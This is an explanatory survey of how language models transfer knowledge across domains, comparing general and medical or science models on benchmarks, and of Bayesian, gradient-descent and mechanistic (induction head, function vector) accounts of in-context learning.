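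For the same reason, Zhao and Ting don't think training a large Transformer on a lot of unlabelled data is enough to make it a "foundation model". In astronomy, they find few clear demonstrations of transfer across instruments, populations and tasks, and they regard robust transfer as uncommon outside language. The evidence for transfer in language models is much stronger, but most of it comes from comparisons of finished products, which are harder to interpret than controlled experiments.

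### The best generalist against the best specialist

If broad training transfers well, a general model should do well in medicine or chemistry even against models with extra training in the field. Two recent benchmarks compare the strongest models of both types, and the general models are clearly ahead in both.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 2,756 cases that patients and doctors had discussed in online medical communities. Each answer was graded against a checklist based on verified physicians' advice. GPT-5.2, a general model, scored 39.2% of the available points. The best medical model, Baichuan M3, scored 25.6%, still ahead of several well-known general models, including Gemini 3 Pro at 18.3%. MedGemma 27B, Google's medical model, scored 5.9%, about the same as the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash at 6.4%.

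These scores have some weaknesses. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did the grading, and the two top-scoring models were also OpenAI's. In a check of 50 cases, GPT-4.1's scores correlated with physicians' at only 0.54. Some models may also have seen older cases during training, since 32 of the 38 scored lower on cases published after their training data ended. But that exposure can't explain the gap between the leaders, since GPT-5.2 earned 36.8% and Baichuan M3 24.5% on cases from January 2026.

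*Science Edge Evaluation*, by Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), tests models, including some of the newest, on 1,116 questions about experimental data, such as spectra and microscope images, in chemistry, biology and materials science. Gemini 4 Argon came first with 54.9%. The 24 general models averaged 37.3%, while the four science models averaged 25.0%, with a best score of 29.0%. All four science models belong to the Intern-S family, so their average reflects that family more than specialisation in general.

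Neither benchmark shows whether specialised training helps or hurts, because the models differ in too many other ways. Yan and colleagues suggest that the general models won because of their greater size and more diverse training. Han and colleagues state that their comparison doesn't separate the effect of specialisation from the effects of size, training or the settings used to run the models. A hospital can still use the results to choose between finished products, but a developer deciding whether to train a model further on medical text needs to know how the same model performs before and after that training.

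### The same model before and after medical training

Three studies come closer to answering the developer's question. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) tested 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and reports each model's win rate, a weighted average of how often it beats the others. *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (Keng and Sun, 2026) tested whether a model could define medical terms from patients' records and recognise which terms a layperson wouldn't understand. *MedMeta* (Ha, Favre and Portet, 2026) had models write the conclusions of 81 meta-analyses, studies that combine the results of earlier research. Other language models scored these conclusions from 0 to 5 against the published ones.

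| Test | Base model | Medical version |
|---|---|---|
| Checkable answers, win rate (Warner and colleagues) | Gemma 3 4B: 0.321 | MedGemma 4B: 0.378 |
| Checkable answers, win rate | Gemma 3 27B: 0.461 | MedGemma 27B: 0.502 |
| Checkable answers, win rate | Qwen3 235B Thinking: 0.603 | Baichuan M3: 0.598 |
| Open-ended answers, win rate | Qwen3 235B Thinking: 0.516 | Baichuan M3: 0.568 |
| Choosing a term's definition (Keng and Sun) | Llama 3.1 8B: 76.1% | UltraMedical 8B: 74.1% |
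| Recognising jargon | Llama 3.1 8B: 58.8% | UltraMedical 8B: 53.1% |
| Conclusions without sources, 0–5 (Ha and colleagues) | Gemma 27B: 1.77 | MedGemma 27B: 2.17 |
| Conclusions with sources, 0–5 | Gemma 27B: 2.58 | MedGemma 27B: 2.72 |

Medical training helped in most of these comparisons, though usually only modestly. The two Gemma pairs are the best evidence in Warner and colleagues' study because the models in each pair are the same size and share a base. The study's figures for another pair, Ling Flash 2.0 and its medical version AntAngelMed, are inconsistent. They rise from 0.517 to 0.552 in the text, but only from 0.487 to 0.489 in a table.

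The jargon study is the clearest case of medical training making a model worse, but the details suggest that the model lost little knowledge. The two models' uncertainty intervals overlap for definitions, so the clear loss was in recognising jargon, where guessing would score 50%. Of the 368 terms that only the medical model got wrong, 367 were ordinary terms it had called jargon. The base model's mistakes were almost all jargon it had called ordinary. The medical model was also more confident, including when it was wrong. Keng and Sun then reduced the influence of the internal components responsible and closed the gap with the base model. Medical training had apparently lowered the model's threshold for calling a term jargon.

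A third type of comparison matches models by size but not by base. Cao and Peng (2026), in *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities*, asked models 1,000 questions about medical images. A quarter were ordinary, and the rest involved an unrelated image, a false assumption or a false suggestion. Overall, the general model Qwen3-VL-4B got 64.2% right and MedGemma-4B got 27.0%. The gap was much smaller on ordinary questions (64.8% to 51.2%) than on questions with a false assumption (74.8% to 2.4%).

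Cao and Peng take this as a warning that training on medical data can give "an illusion of progress", because a model may gain medical knowledge without becoming harder to mislead. That is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it because Google built MedGemma-4B on Gemma 3, not Qwen3-VL. Without Gemma 3's score, we can't tell whether medical training caused the weakness. The benchmark shows that a model can have reasonable knowledge of medical images and still accept nearly every false assumption in a question about them.

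### When breadth wins and what domain training adds

The two sets of results are compatible because the choice of base model often matters more than the specialised training. In Warner and colleagues' study, the average win rate rises from 0.455 for small models to 0.502 for medium ones and 0.546 for large ones. Medical training raised MedGemma 27B's win rate by 0.041, about the average difference between one size class and the next. The models available only through a company's servers averaged 0.645. A specialist can therefore beat its own base model and still lose to a larger or newer general model, or even to a smaller one. Qwen3 14B Thinking, a general model about half the size of MedGemma 27B, had a win rate of 0.544, compared with 0.502 for MedGemma. Some of that advantage may come from its training to reason step by step before answering.

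Breadth also helps when the difficulty is applying knowledge to a particular case. GPT-4.1 classified the worst answers in Yan and colleagues' study and attributed 35–48% of the failures to ignoring or failing to integrate the patient's circumstances, such as other illnesses. For the leading models, it attributed no more than 8% to missing knowledge and no more than 8% to invented facts. More medical text won't necessarily help a model take the patient's circumstances into account. However, a model's classification of errors is weak evidence, and searching medical literature did help on recent cases. It raised Qwen3-14B's score from 8.7% to 15.5%, but GPT-5.2's only from 36.8% to 37.2%.

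Domain training is most useful when a model has to rely on what is already in its weights. Ha and colleagues found that MedGemma scored 0.40 points higher than Gemma when neither model had source material. Human raters saw a similar difference on 20 of the meta-analyses, but it wasn't statistically significant. When both models were given the abstracts of the original studies, the difference shrank to 0.14 and wasn't significant for either kind of judge. The abstracts raised Gemma's score by 0.81, about twice as much as medical training did. So when the relevant documents are available, a general model given those documents may be a better choice than a specialised model without them.

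There are still good reasons to specialise. A clinic that can't send patients' records to an outside company may need a model small enough to run on its own machines, and medical training raised the win rate of the 4-billion-weight Gemma by 0.057. Training can also target a particular kind of work. Baichuan M3 did slightly worse than its base model on questions with checkable answers but clearly better on open-ended ones.

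When a model gets its knowledge from the context, its answer depends on the quality of that context. Ha and colleagues also gave the models abstracts in which they had reversed the factual claims. Every model, general or medical, turned the false claims into a coherent conclusion, and scores fell to around 1 out of 5, lower than when the models had only the title. Following the abstracts was somewhat reasonable, since the task was to summarise them, but none of the models made good use of its own medical knowledge to reject the false claims.

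## Mathematical accounts of learning from the context

A theory of in-context learning should explain how a model combines what it learned in pretraining with the information in the prompt, including cases such as Ha and colleagues' reversed abstracts, where the prompt outweighed pretraining. In the Bayesian account, pretraining gives the model expectations about which tasks are likely, and the context updates them. In the gradient-descent account, the model's layers fit a small formula to the examples in the prompt, much as training fits the weights to data.

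### Pretraining as a prior over hidden tasks

Wikipedia biographies tend to give a person's name, then their nationality, then their occupation. A language model that recognises this pattern early in an article can predict what kind of word comes next. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) calls such a pattern a latent concept because no label in the text identifies it. One of the paper's prompts contains "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". Biographies aren't written like this, but the examples also go from name to nationality, and GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability.

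Xie and colleagues write the model's prediction as an average over all concepts:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

The first factor is the right prediction if the concept were known. The second is the probability of the concept given the prompt, which follows from Bayes' rule:

p(concept | prompt) ∝ p(prompt | concept) · p(concept)

Here p(concept) is the prior, meaning how common the concept was in pretraining, and ∝ means the probabilities still need rescaling to add up to 1. Statisticians call the whole average the posterior predictive distribution. The network's weights encode the prior and the updating rule, so they don't need to change for a new prompt.

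Minimising prediction loss over many tasks pushes a language model towards Bayes' rule, even though nobody programs the rule into it. In *Learning Source Structure*, Feder and Urbanke (2026) trained small Transformers on sequences of zeros and ones, each generated by one of two coins picked at random. One coin gives a 1 with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2. Of 1,000 sequences, about 400 from the first coin and 100 from the second begin with a 1. The next token is also a 1 in 320 of the first group and 20 of the second, or 340 out of 500. The model cannot tell these 500 sequences apart after one token, so it must give them all the same forecast, and the forecast with the lowest average loss is the true frequency, 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After a single 1, the first coin has a probability of 0.8, so the probability that the next token is a 1 is 0.8 × 0.8 +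 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

The argument holds for any family of tasks:

expected loss of a predictor = expected loss of the Bayesian predictor + average divergence between their forecasts

The divergence is zero if the two forecasts are identical and positive otherwise, so the Bayesian forecast, or posterior predictive, is the unique minimiser of the loss. Fan (2026) states this as a theorem in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*.

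The theorem identifies the target of training, but a real model may not reach it. Feder and Urbanke's coin models came very close. When tested on the two coins, a model trained on only those coins had a total loss over 256 predictions that was 2.293 bits lower than that of a model trained on coins of every possible bias. Exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits. In a harder task, tokens stood for pairs of hidden values, and the code changed from one sequence to the next. Two-layer models did slightly worse than a Bayesian predictor that ignored the pairs. Eight-layer models with more training had an excess loss of about 0.040 bits per token after 1,024 tokens, close to the full Bayesian predictor's 0.038.

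### A user who prefers short answers

The same arithmetic applies to an assistant that has to work out whether a user prefers short or long answers. Suppose that both preferences are equally common, and that each signal, such as "too long" or "tell me more", is four times likelier under the true preference than under the other. Then

odds of "short" to "long" = 4^(signals for short − signals for long)

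Three signals for "short" give odds of 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5%. Ten give 1,048,576 to 1. A few messages are therefore enough to identify a preference if it is one of a small number of familiar types.

The model needs more evidence when there are more types of user, but the amount grows slowly. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes an upper bound on the error of log(N)/τ, where N is the number of components in a mixture and τ is the length of the context. A simple version of this bound follows from the formula above. With N equally likely types of user, the Bayesian average gives any series of signals at least 1/N of the probability that the correct type gives it, so the total penalty for not knowing the type is at most ln N. For 1,000 types, the penalty is at most 6.9, or an average of 0.069 per signal over 100 signals.

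Users with unusual preferences still do worse at the start. If 95% of users in the training data prefer short answers, the prior odds are 19 to 1. After two signals for "long", the odds still favour "short" by 19 to 16, and a third signal reverses them. This prior minimises the average loss across users but can still serve some of them badly. *Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related difficulty for Transformers that estimate statistical quantities from data. Its guarantee of good estimates covers most populations drawn from a distribution, but a guarantee for one fixed population could require exponentially more training examples as the prior becomes more complex.

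The formula also implies that a longer history can make an assistant slower to notice that a user's preferences have changed. Suppose the user gives ten signals for "short", then starts a new job and wants long answers. After five contrary signals, the odds in favour of "short" are still 1,024 to 1, and they become even only after ten. This is the correct inference if preferences never change, because an old signal is then as informative as a recent one.

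Feder and Urbanke observed this kind of slowness in Transformers trained on sources that stayed the same throughout each sequence. Each test token was a pair whose halves followed separate transition probabilities. After 256 tokens, they replaced one or both sets of probabilities without any signal in the text. 768 tokens after both were replaced, the loss was still 0.350 bits per token higher than it would have been without the change. The Bayesian analysis predicted that replacing both sets would raise the loss by twice as much as replacing one, which would be 0.345 bits. Any predictor that treats the two halves separately and alike would show this doubling, so it is weak evidence for Bayesian inference. However, the model's loss also tracked the Bayesian predictor's through the jump and the slow decline.

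The Bayesian remedy is a prior that allows for change. In the example, suppose the user's preference has a 5% chance of switching between one signal and the next. The odds then never rise above about 57 to 1, however many signals for "short" arrive, and two contrary signals are enough to make "long" more likely. The disadvantage is that a user whose preference hasn't changed will also send two misleading signals in a row 4% of the time, if each signal is right with probability 0.8. Web text contains many people who change their minds, so a language model may have learned a prior of this kind. But to apply it well to stored notes, the model needs to know how old the notes are.

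### Prompts unlike the training data

The argument from prediction loss applies to sequences like those in training, but prompts made of examples are different. In the biography prompt, "German" comes just before "Mahatma Gandhi", an unlikely transition in ordinary text under any concept.

Xie and colleagues' main theorem deals with this problem. It assumes that pretraining documents come from hidden Markov models, in which a sequence of hidden states generates the words and the concept sets the probabilities of moving between states. With n examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is exp(n·r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. For a user who consistently asks for short answers, r is −ln 4, and three signals give exp(−3 ln 4) = 1/64, as before. The unnatural joins between examples can raise r, but the theorem shows that with enough examples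 the right concept still outweighs the wrong one, if each example carries more information about the concept than the joins can distort. In the preference example, a distortion of up to a factor of 2 per signal would leave odds of at least 8 to 1 in favour of the right concept after three signals, while a factor above 4 could reverse the result. Longer examples help because every word in them provides evidence, including the words in the question.

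To test this, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text came from only one concept, and when it contained every possible transition between tokens at random. The text therefore needed both variety and hidden structure for the model to infer.

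In-context learning also failed when the prompt used concepts that were absent from pretraining. This suggests that a model might struggle with something like a user's private shorthand for her laboratory samples. But a model trained on five concepts has very little to combine, whereas a large language model has been trained on many glossaries and definitions and may treat an entry in the user's shorthand as a new instance of a familiar pattern. Xie and colleagues similarly suggest that a model could handle a new combination of meaning and grammar if it had learned general operations such as copying and reordering.

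Some of their results are harder to explain. A 16-layer Transformer reached 84.7% accuracy in context and a 12-layer one 81.2%, although both had the same validation loss. The uncertainty intervals overlap, however, and the advantage was not consistent. With two other vocabularies, the 16-layer model scored 88.7% against 84.6% in one case and 98.1% against 98.4% in the other. The order of the examples also mattered, with accuracy varying by 10 to 40% between arrangements of the same four examples. If examples are drawn independently from one task, a Bayesian predictor should give the same answer in any order. Fan regards sensitivity to order as a way in which real models deviate from the Bayesian ideal.

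### One attention layer as one step of least squares

The Bayesian account describes the best prediction but not how a network would compute it, whereas the gradient-descent account proposes a mechanism. Gradient descent repeatedly adjusts a quantity in the direction that reduces an error, and it is the basis for training neural networks. Akyürek and colleagues showed how several Transformer layers together could perform one such step on examples in the prompt. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023), developed in parallel, presents a simpler construction that needs only one attention layer.

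Suppose the prompt contains pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ), and the task is to predict the answer for a new input q. A simple approach is to assume that y = w·x and choose w to minimise the squared error:

L(w) = ½ Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)²

The slope of this error with respect to w is Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ. A gradient step moves w against the slope by an amount set by the step size η:

w_new = w − η Σ (w·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ

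Starting from w = 0, this becomes w_new = η Σ yᵢ·xᵢ, and the prediction for q is

w_new · q = Σ (η·yᵢ)·(xᵢ·q)

An attention layer computes a sum of the same form. It derives a key and a value from each example and a query from the new input, then scores each example by the dot product of its key and the query. In linear attention, a simplified version, the output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its score. If the keys are xᵢ, the query is q and the values are η·yᵢ, the output equals the prediction after one gradient step.

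For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.2, the new weight w is 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2. The prediction for an input of 3 is then 6. In the attention layer, the scores are 1×3 = 3 and 2×3 = 6, the values are 0.4 and 0.8, and the output is 0.4×3 + 0.8×6 = 6. Von Oswald and colleagues average the error over the examples, so the equivalent step size in their notation is 0.4. The layer never stores w as a separate number, and the network's own weights stay fixed.

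More layers can take more steps. With a step size of 0.1, the first layer gives a weight of 1 and a prediction of 3. It then subtracts its predictions from the known answers, leaving errors of 1 and 2. The second layer applies the same calculation to these errors, which adds 0.5 to the weight and raises the prediction to 4.5. Each further layer halves the remaining distance to 6.

### What training finds

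A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training might find different ones. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on a stream of random regression tasks, each with ten examples. Its error matched the error of one gradient step with the best step size. After correcting for scale, they could average the trained weights with the hand-built ones without changing the error. This is much stronger evidence than similar predictions alone, since different algorithms often give the same answer on easy problems.

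The match is less direct for deeper models. They did better than the same number of ordinary gradient steps, but matched a variant that also transforms the inputs to make the problem easier to solve. For five-layer models with different weights in each layer, simply averaging the weights no longer worked, so the evidence for these models is mostly that the predictions agree.

Theoretical work on what training favours supports a similar conclusion. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, analysed linear Transformers trained on random regression problems. According to the summary in Ott's *Context Collapse* (2025), the best single layer performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. These sizes depend on the statistics of the tasks, such as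 how much each input varies. Ott also studied a two-layer model whose layers shared weights. For contexts of 15 or more examples, its best solution also rotated the direction of the step, so even a very simple model can depart from the textbook algorithm.

### Objections to the gradient-descent account

The exact construction depends on linear attention, which current language models generally don't use. Standard attention applies a function called softmax, which turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. In the worked example, the scores of 3 and 6 become shares of about 0.05 and 0.95. If the values are the known answers, 2 and 4, the output is about 3.9. This output is a weighted average of the two values, so it can't reach the correct answer of 6 without further processing. When von Oswald and colleagues trained models with softmax, they saw some agreement with gradient descent,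 but less than with linear attention.

The construction also puts each input and its answer in a single token, whereas in text they come one after the other. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a two-layer model could learn to handle inputs and answers in separate tokens. The first layer apparently copied each answer into the same token as its input, and the second performed the gradient step. Training took about ten times longer, and the first layer needed softmax.

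A larger objection is that all these models were small and trained specifically on regression problems, whereas language models acquire in-context learning as a by-product of predicting text. A network can learn gradient descent when its training consists of little else, but this doesn't establish that a language model does the same when a user gives it three examples of her preferred email style. Von Oswald and colleagues expect their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process" and allow that in-context learning may have several mechanisms. Xie and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, and these learned in context better than Transformers on the artificial text. So at least some in-context learning doesn't need attention, which the construction relies on.

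### Attempts to join the accounts

The worked example shows why the two accounts can agree. Suppose the unknown weight w has a bell-shaped (Gaussian) prior centred on 0, and the answers contain Gaussian noise. The Bayesian estimate of w is

w = Σ xᵢ·yᵢ / (Σ xᵢ² + λ)

where λ is the variance of the noise divided by the variance of the prior. For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), this is 10/(5 + λ). With no noise, λ is 0 and the estimate is 2. With λ = 1 it is 1.67, because the prior pulls it towards zero. A single gradient step from zero gives the same estimate if the step size is 1/(5 + λ). Training on many tasks can therefore store a prior in the step size, and the resulting layer performs gradient descent and Bayesian inference at once.

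Statisticians know this estimate as ridge regression. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) proves a more general version of the connection. It compares methods that explicitly fit parameters to a context with methods that adapt implicitly, as a prompted model does. With squared error, fixed features and a linear output, both are equivalent to kernel ridge regression, which predicts a new answer from known ones according to how similar the inputs and contexts are. These conditions exclude a language model that chooses words and builds its features from the prompt.

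*When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (Raj and Reddy, 2026) examines how the benefit of depth depends on the prior. In their theory, each layer extracts a limited amount of information from the context, and later layers can use it to decide what to extract next. With a Gaussian prior, this does not help, because the remaining uncertainty depends on what the model measures but not on the result. A single layer with the same total capacity does equally well. With a tree-like prior, the first result shows which branch to examine. For instance, a model might first establish whether a user wants help with code or prose, and then look for a preferred programming language if the answer is code. Trained linear-attention models matched the theory's quantitative predictions, including the advantage of several layers for tree-like priors.

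Feder and Urbanke suggest that attention collects the relevant counts from the context, and that the feed-forward parts of the network, which process each token separately, turn them into a forecast. This account doesn't depend on regression. In the preference example, attention would count the signals for "short" and "long", and the feed-forward part would convert the difference into odds. But they point out that a model can match the Bayesian loss without computing a posterior.

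These proposals share the idea that the Bayesian account specifies the best prediction and gradient descent is one way to compute or approximate it. Fan calls the two views complementary, and *The Bayesian Reflex* (2026) notes that several layers can run an iterative algorithm that converges on the Bayesian prediction under certain conditions. This reading seems the most sensible one for linear regression. It is less convincing for language models, because nobody can write down their prior or the family of tasks.

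### Predictions that still separate them

The two accounts differ most clearly on tasks outside the pretraining distribution. Suppose a model has only ever seen tasks in which w is 0 or 1. Given the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), an exact Bayesian predictor must average the predictions of those two tasks, so its prediction for an input of 3 can't exceed 3. A gradient step of 0.2 still gives 6. If a model learned a task outside its pretraining distribution, that would therefore be evidence against a narrow prior, although a Bayesian could always reply that the prior was broader than it seemed.

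Tests with unusually large inputs can favour gradient descent over Bayesian inference as an account of in-context learning. For the pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), the correct weight is still 2, and a Bayesian predictor designed for noiseless straight lines would find it at any scale. A single gradient step with a step size of 0.2 gives 0.2 × (2 + 18) = 4, twice the correct value, because that step size suits smaller inputs. When von Oswald and colleagues gave their trained layer larger inputs than it had seen in training, its error rose as gradient descent's did. For that model, at least, gradient descent is a better description than exact Bayesian inference.

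Changing preferences separate the accounts less clearly. The linear attention layer also has no built-in way to forget, because it adds up all the examples without discounting older ones. If signals for "short" count as +1 and signals for "long" as −1, ten signals for "short" followed by five for "long" still give a positive total, and it takes ten signals for "long" to cancel the original ten. The order of the examples doesn't affect the sum, so the sensitivity to order in Xie and colleagues' experiments counts against the simplest version of both accounts.

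A more specific test of the Bayesian account concerns how forecasts change as evidence arrives. After three signals for "short", the probability that the next signal will also be for "short" is 0.791. If it is, the forecast rises to 0.798, and if it isn't, the forecast falls to 0.765. The average of these two forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, is exactly 0.791. When the order of the data carries no information, a Bayesian predictor's expected next forecast always equals its current one, which is called the martingale property. This property can be tested without knowing the model's prior, and *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large language models violate it.

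## Experiments on how language models use what is in their context

The mathematical accounts describe calculations that a network could perform on a prompt. To find out which ones a trained language model performs, researchers study its components, usually by switching one off and measuring what the model can no longer do. Most of this work concerns attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that score tokens for relevance. Each layer has several heads that run in parallel. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, has 16 heads in each of its 28 layers, or 448 in total.

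### Induction heads

After the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a language model is likely to continue with "sat". Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, explain this with a pair of attention heads in different layers. The first head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the model's representation of "sat" records that it came after "cat". When the model reaches the second "cat", the other head, called an induction head, finds the token that came after the earlier "cat" and raises the probability of that token, "sat", as the next word.

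Induction heads apply the rule "A was followed by B, so the next A will be too", whatever A and B are. Olsson and colleagues identify them by testing models on repeated sequences of random tokens, which the models could not have learned in training. This partly answers the question about a user's private shorthand for her laboratory samples. If her notes contain "KX9 liver", an induction head can complete a later "KX9" with "liver" even if the code never appeared in the training data. Copying can also cause errors. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter* mentions "Mrs Dursley" twice before "Mrs Potter", and models became worse at predicting "Potter" there once they had induction heads.

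To measure how much a model gains from context, Olsson and colleagues compared its average loss on the 50th token of a text with its loss on the 500th. The difference was below 0.15 early in training, then rose abruptly between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens and stayed around 0.4. At that level, the model gives the correct 500th token roughly 1.5 times the probability it gives the correct 50th (e^0.4 ≈ 1.5). Induction heads formed in the same period. The exception was a one-layer model, which gained little from context and can't contain the pair of heads in successive layers that induction requires.

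Two experiments by Olsson and colleagues support the view that induction heads help models use context. In the first, they changed the design so that a single layer could look up tokens by what came before them, and one-layer models then showed the same jump in how well they used context. In the second, they removed induction heads from small trained models, and in models with only attention layers, almost all the gain from context disappeared. They did not run removal tests on their largest models, so the evidence there was mostly that induction heads formed at the same time as the jump. Other mechanisms that need more than one layer could also have appeared then.

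### Function vectors

A model can complete "hot → cold, up → down, big →" with "small", which literal copying can't explain because the word isn't in the prompt. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023), Todd, Li and colleagues looked for where the model represents the task itself. They first recorded each attention head's average output on prompts that demonstrated a task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then gave the model prompts with the answers shuffled between examples, so that the pairs no longer showed any rule. While the model processed one of these prompts, they replaced a single head's output with the recorded average and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

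"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" selected the ten attention heads in GPT-J with the largest effect across tasks and added up their average outputs for one task. The resulting list of numbers is called a function vector. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J answered 5.5% of questions correctly across six tasks. Adding the task's vector to the model's internal state raised this to 57.5%. For Llama 2 with 70 billion weights, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only questions that the model could already answer with ten good examples, so they show how much of that ability the vector reproduces. The method also worked in ordinary sentences. After the words 'The word "x", means', GPT-J produced the opposite of x in 55.2% of cases with the vector for opposites and 1.5% without it.

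Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found much the same thing with a simpler method. They gave a model some examples followed by an unrelated question, and saved its internal state, a vector, at the arrow just before the answer. They then inserted that vector while the model processed a different question with no examples. Across 18 tasks, models kept about 80–90% of the accuracy they had with examples in the prompt. With neither examples nor vector, their accuracy was only 10–20%. The vector could even override examples that were present. When the prompt showed how to put verbs into the past tense and the inserted vector came from a task about "-ing" forms, the model gave the "-ing" form 95% of the time.

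These tasks were simple, and Hendel and colleagues tested only one-token answers. They did not explain how the model builds or uses the vector. Raj and Reddy altered intermediate representations in small linear-attention models and found that an early version of the vector guides what later layers read from the context.

### Which heads few-shot learning depends on

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with the heads that produce function vectors in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. Each prompt contained ten examples of a task. They switched off 1% to 20% of the heads by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks.

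Removing either induction heads or function-vector heads reduced accuracy, and removing function-vector heads reduced it more. But heads that score highly as one type also tend to score fairly highly as the other, so the researchers repeated the experiment without removing the heads that overlapped. When the top 2% of function-vector heads were left in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights reduced accuracy no more than removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

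Yin and Steinhardt disagree with Olsson and colleagues mostly because the two teams used different measures, so both can be right. When Yin and Steinhardt looked at the difference in loss between early and late tokens, they also found that induction heads usually mattered more, though by a smaller margin in larger models. Predicting the 500th token better often requires only repeating a name, while few-shot accuracy requires applying a rule to a new case. In personalisation, recalling a user's address seems similar to repeating a name, and writing in her style seems similar to applying a rule, but neither team tested this.

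The two mechanisms also seem to be connected. In the Pythia models, for which Yin and Steinhardt had snapshots from training, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had earlier behaved as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction heads, the simpler mechanism, help the model learn the more complex one.

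Later work broadly supports the distinction but suggests that induction heads matter more in some settings. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences that they could learn only from the context. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights did no better than chance without their induction heads, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found Yin and Steinhardt's pattern in three more models, including one that gained layers during training and one that ran some layers more than once. Those two models relied more on induction heads than the standard model did, especially late in a long text. How a model uses its context therefore depends partly on its design,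 and results from small open models may not carry over exactly to current assistants.

### How varied the training tasks must be

Both mechanisms come out of training, which raises the question of what the training data must contain. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, varied the number of training tasks while keeping the total amount of training fixed. Each task was a rule that multiplied each of eight input numbers by its own hidden coefficient, summed the results and added some noise. A prompt contained up to 16 examples of one rule. Every training prompt used a rule from a fixed list, and the test used rules that weren't on the list.

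Raventós and colleagues compared the model with two ideal predictors. The first assumes that the rule is on the training list and averages over the rules that fit the examples. The second, ridge regression, allows any coefficients. With up to about 64 training rules, the model's predictions were close to the first predictor's, and it did very well on familiar rules but poorly on new ones. As the list grew, the model moved towards ridge regression much faster than the first predictor did.

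The threshold lay between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, more training on the same list made the model rely more on the list. Above it, more training improved performance on new rules, even though the model saw each listed rule thousands of times and would have had a lower training loss by using the list. Larger models had a higher threshold, so they needed a greater variety of rules before they stopped relying on the ones they had seen. Weight decay, a penalty that keeps the weights small, lowered the threshold.

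This is the kind of evidence against a narrow Bayesian prior that the thought experiment with weights of 0 and 1 showed was needed. But the new tasks differed from the training tasks only in their coefficients, which came from the same bell-shaped distribution. For personalisation, the closest equivalent would be a user with an unfamiliar combination of familiar preferences, not one who wants something of an entirely new kind.

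Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, offer a higher-level Bayesian explanation that describes the model as a weighted mixture of two strategies, one memorising the training tasks and the other generalising to the whole family of tasks. The weights depend on how well each strategy predicts the training data and how complex it is. A list of 20,000 rules is much more complex than ridge regression, so a model at first favours the generalising strategy. But the memorising strategy predicts the training data slightly better, and with enough training that advantage can outweigh its complexity.

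Their formula has three free parameters and closely predicted the outputs of Transformers throughout training in three settings: regression, classification and guessing the mixture of balls in an urn. According to the theory, doubling the number of tasks should more than double the training needed before the model switches to memorising. Raventós and colleagues saw no such switch above the threshold in a smaller model, even after 2 million steps, but under the theory it could still come later.

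### In-context learning that fades

The switch from a general method to memorised answers also occurred in an experiment with images. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, trained models on handwritten characters. Each prompt had eight labelled characters, then a ninth for the model to label. At least one of the eight was always the same type as the ninth, so the model could copy its label. But each type kept the same label throughout training, so the model could also memorise the labels and ignore the examples.

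To see which method the model used, the researchers replaced the usual labels with 0 and 1, assigned at random in each prompt, so memorised labels were useless. Accuracy first rose well above chance and later fell back, while the training loss kept improving. An earlier study with the same settings missed the decline because it stopped after 500,000 steps, before accuracy peaked. Accuracy also declined in deeper models. The decline was slower with more types of character, and when some types were common and many were rare. A penalty on large weights seemed to prevent it.

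In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) studied a two-layer model whose prompts contained only two labelled characters. By the end of training, the model still chose between the two labels in the prompt, but it used its memory to decide which one matched the character it had to label. When the researchers swapped the labels, the model followed the prompt early in training and its memory later on. During this transition, the second layer hardly changed, but the heads in the first layer stopped copying information from the previous token, which is the first step of induction.

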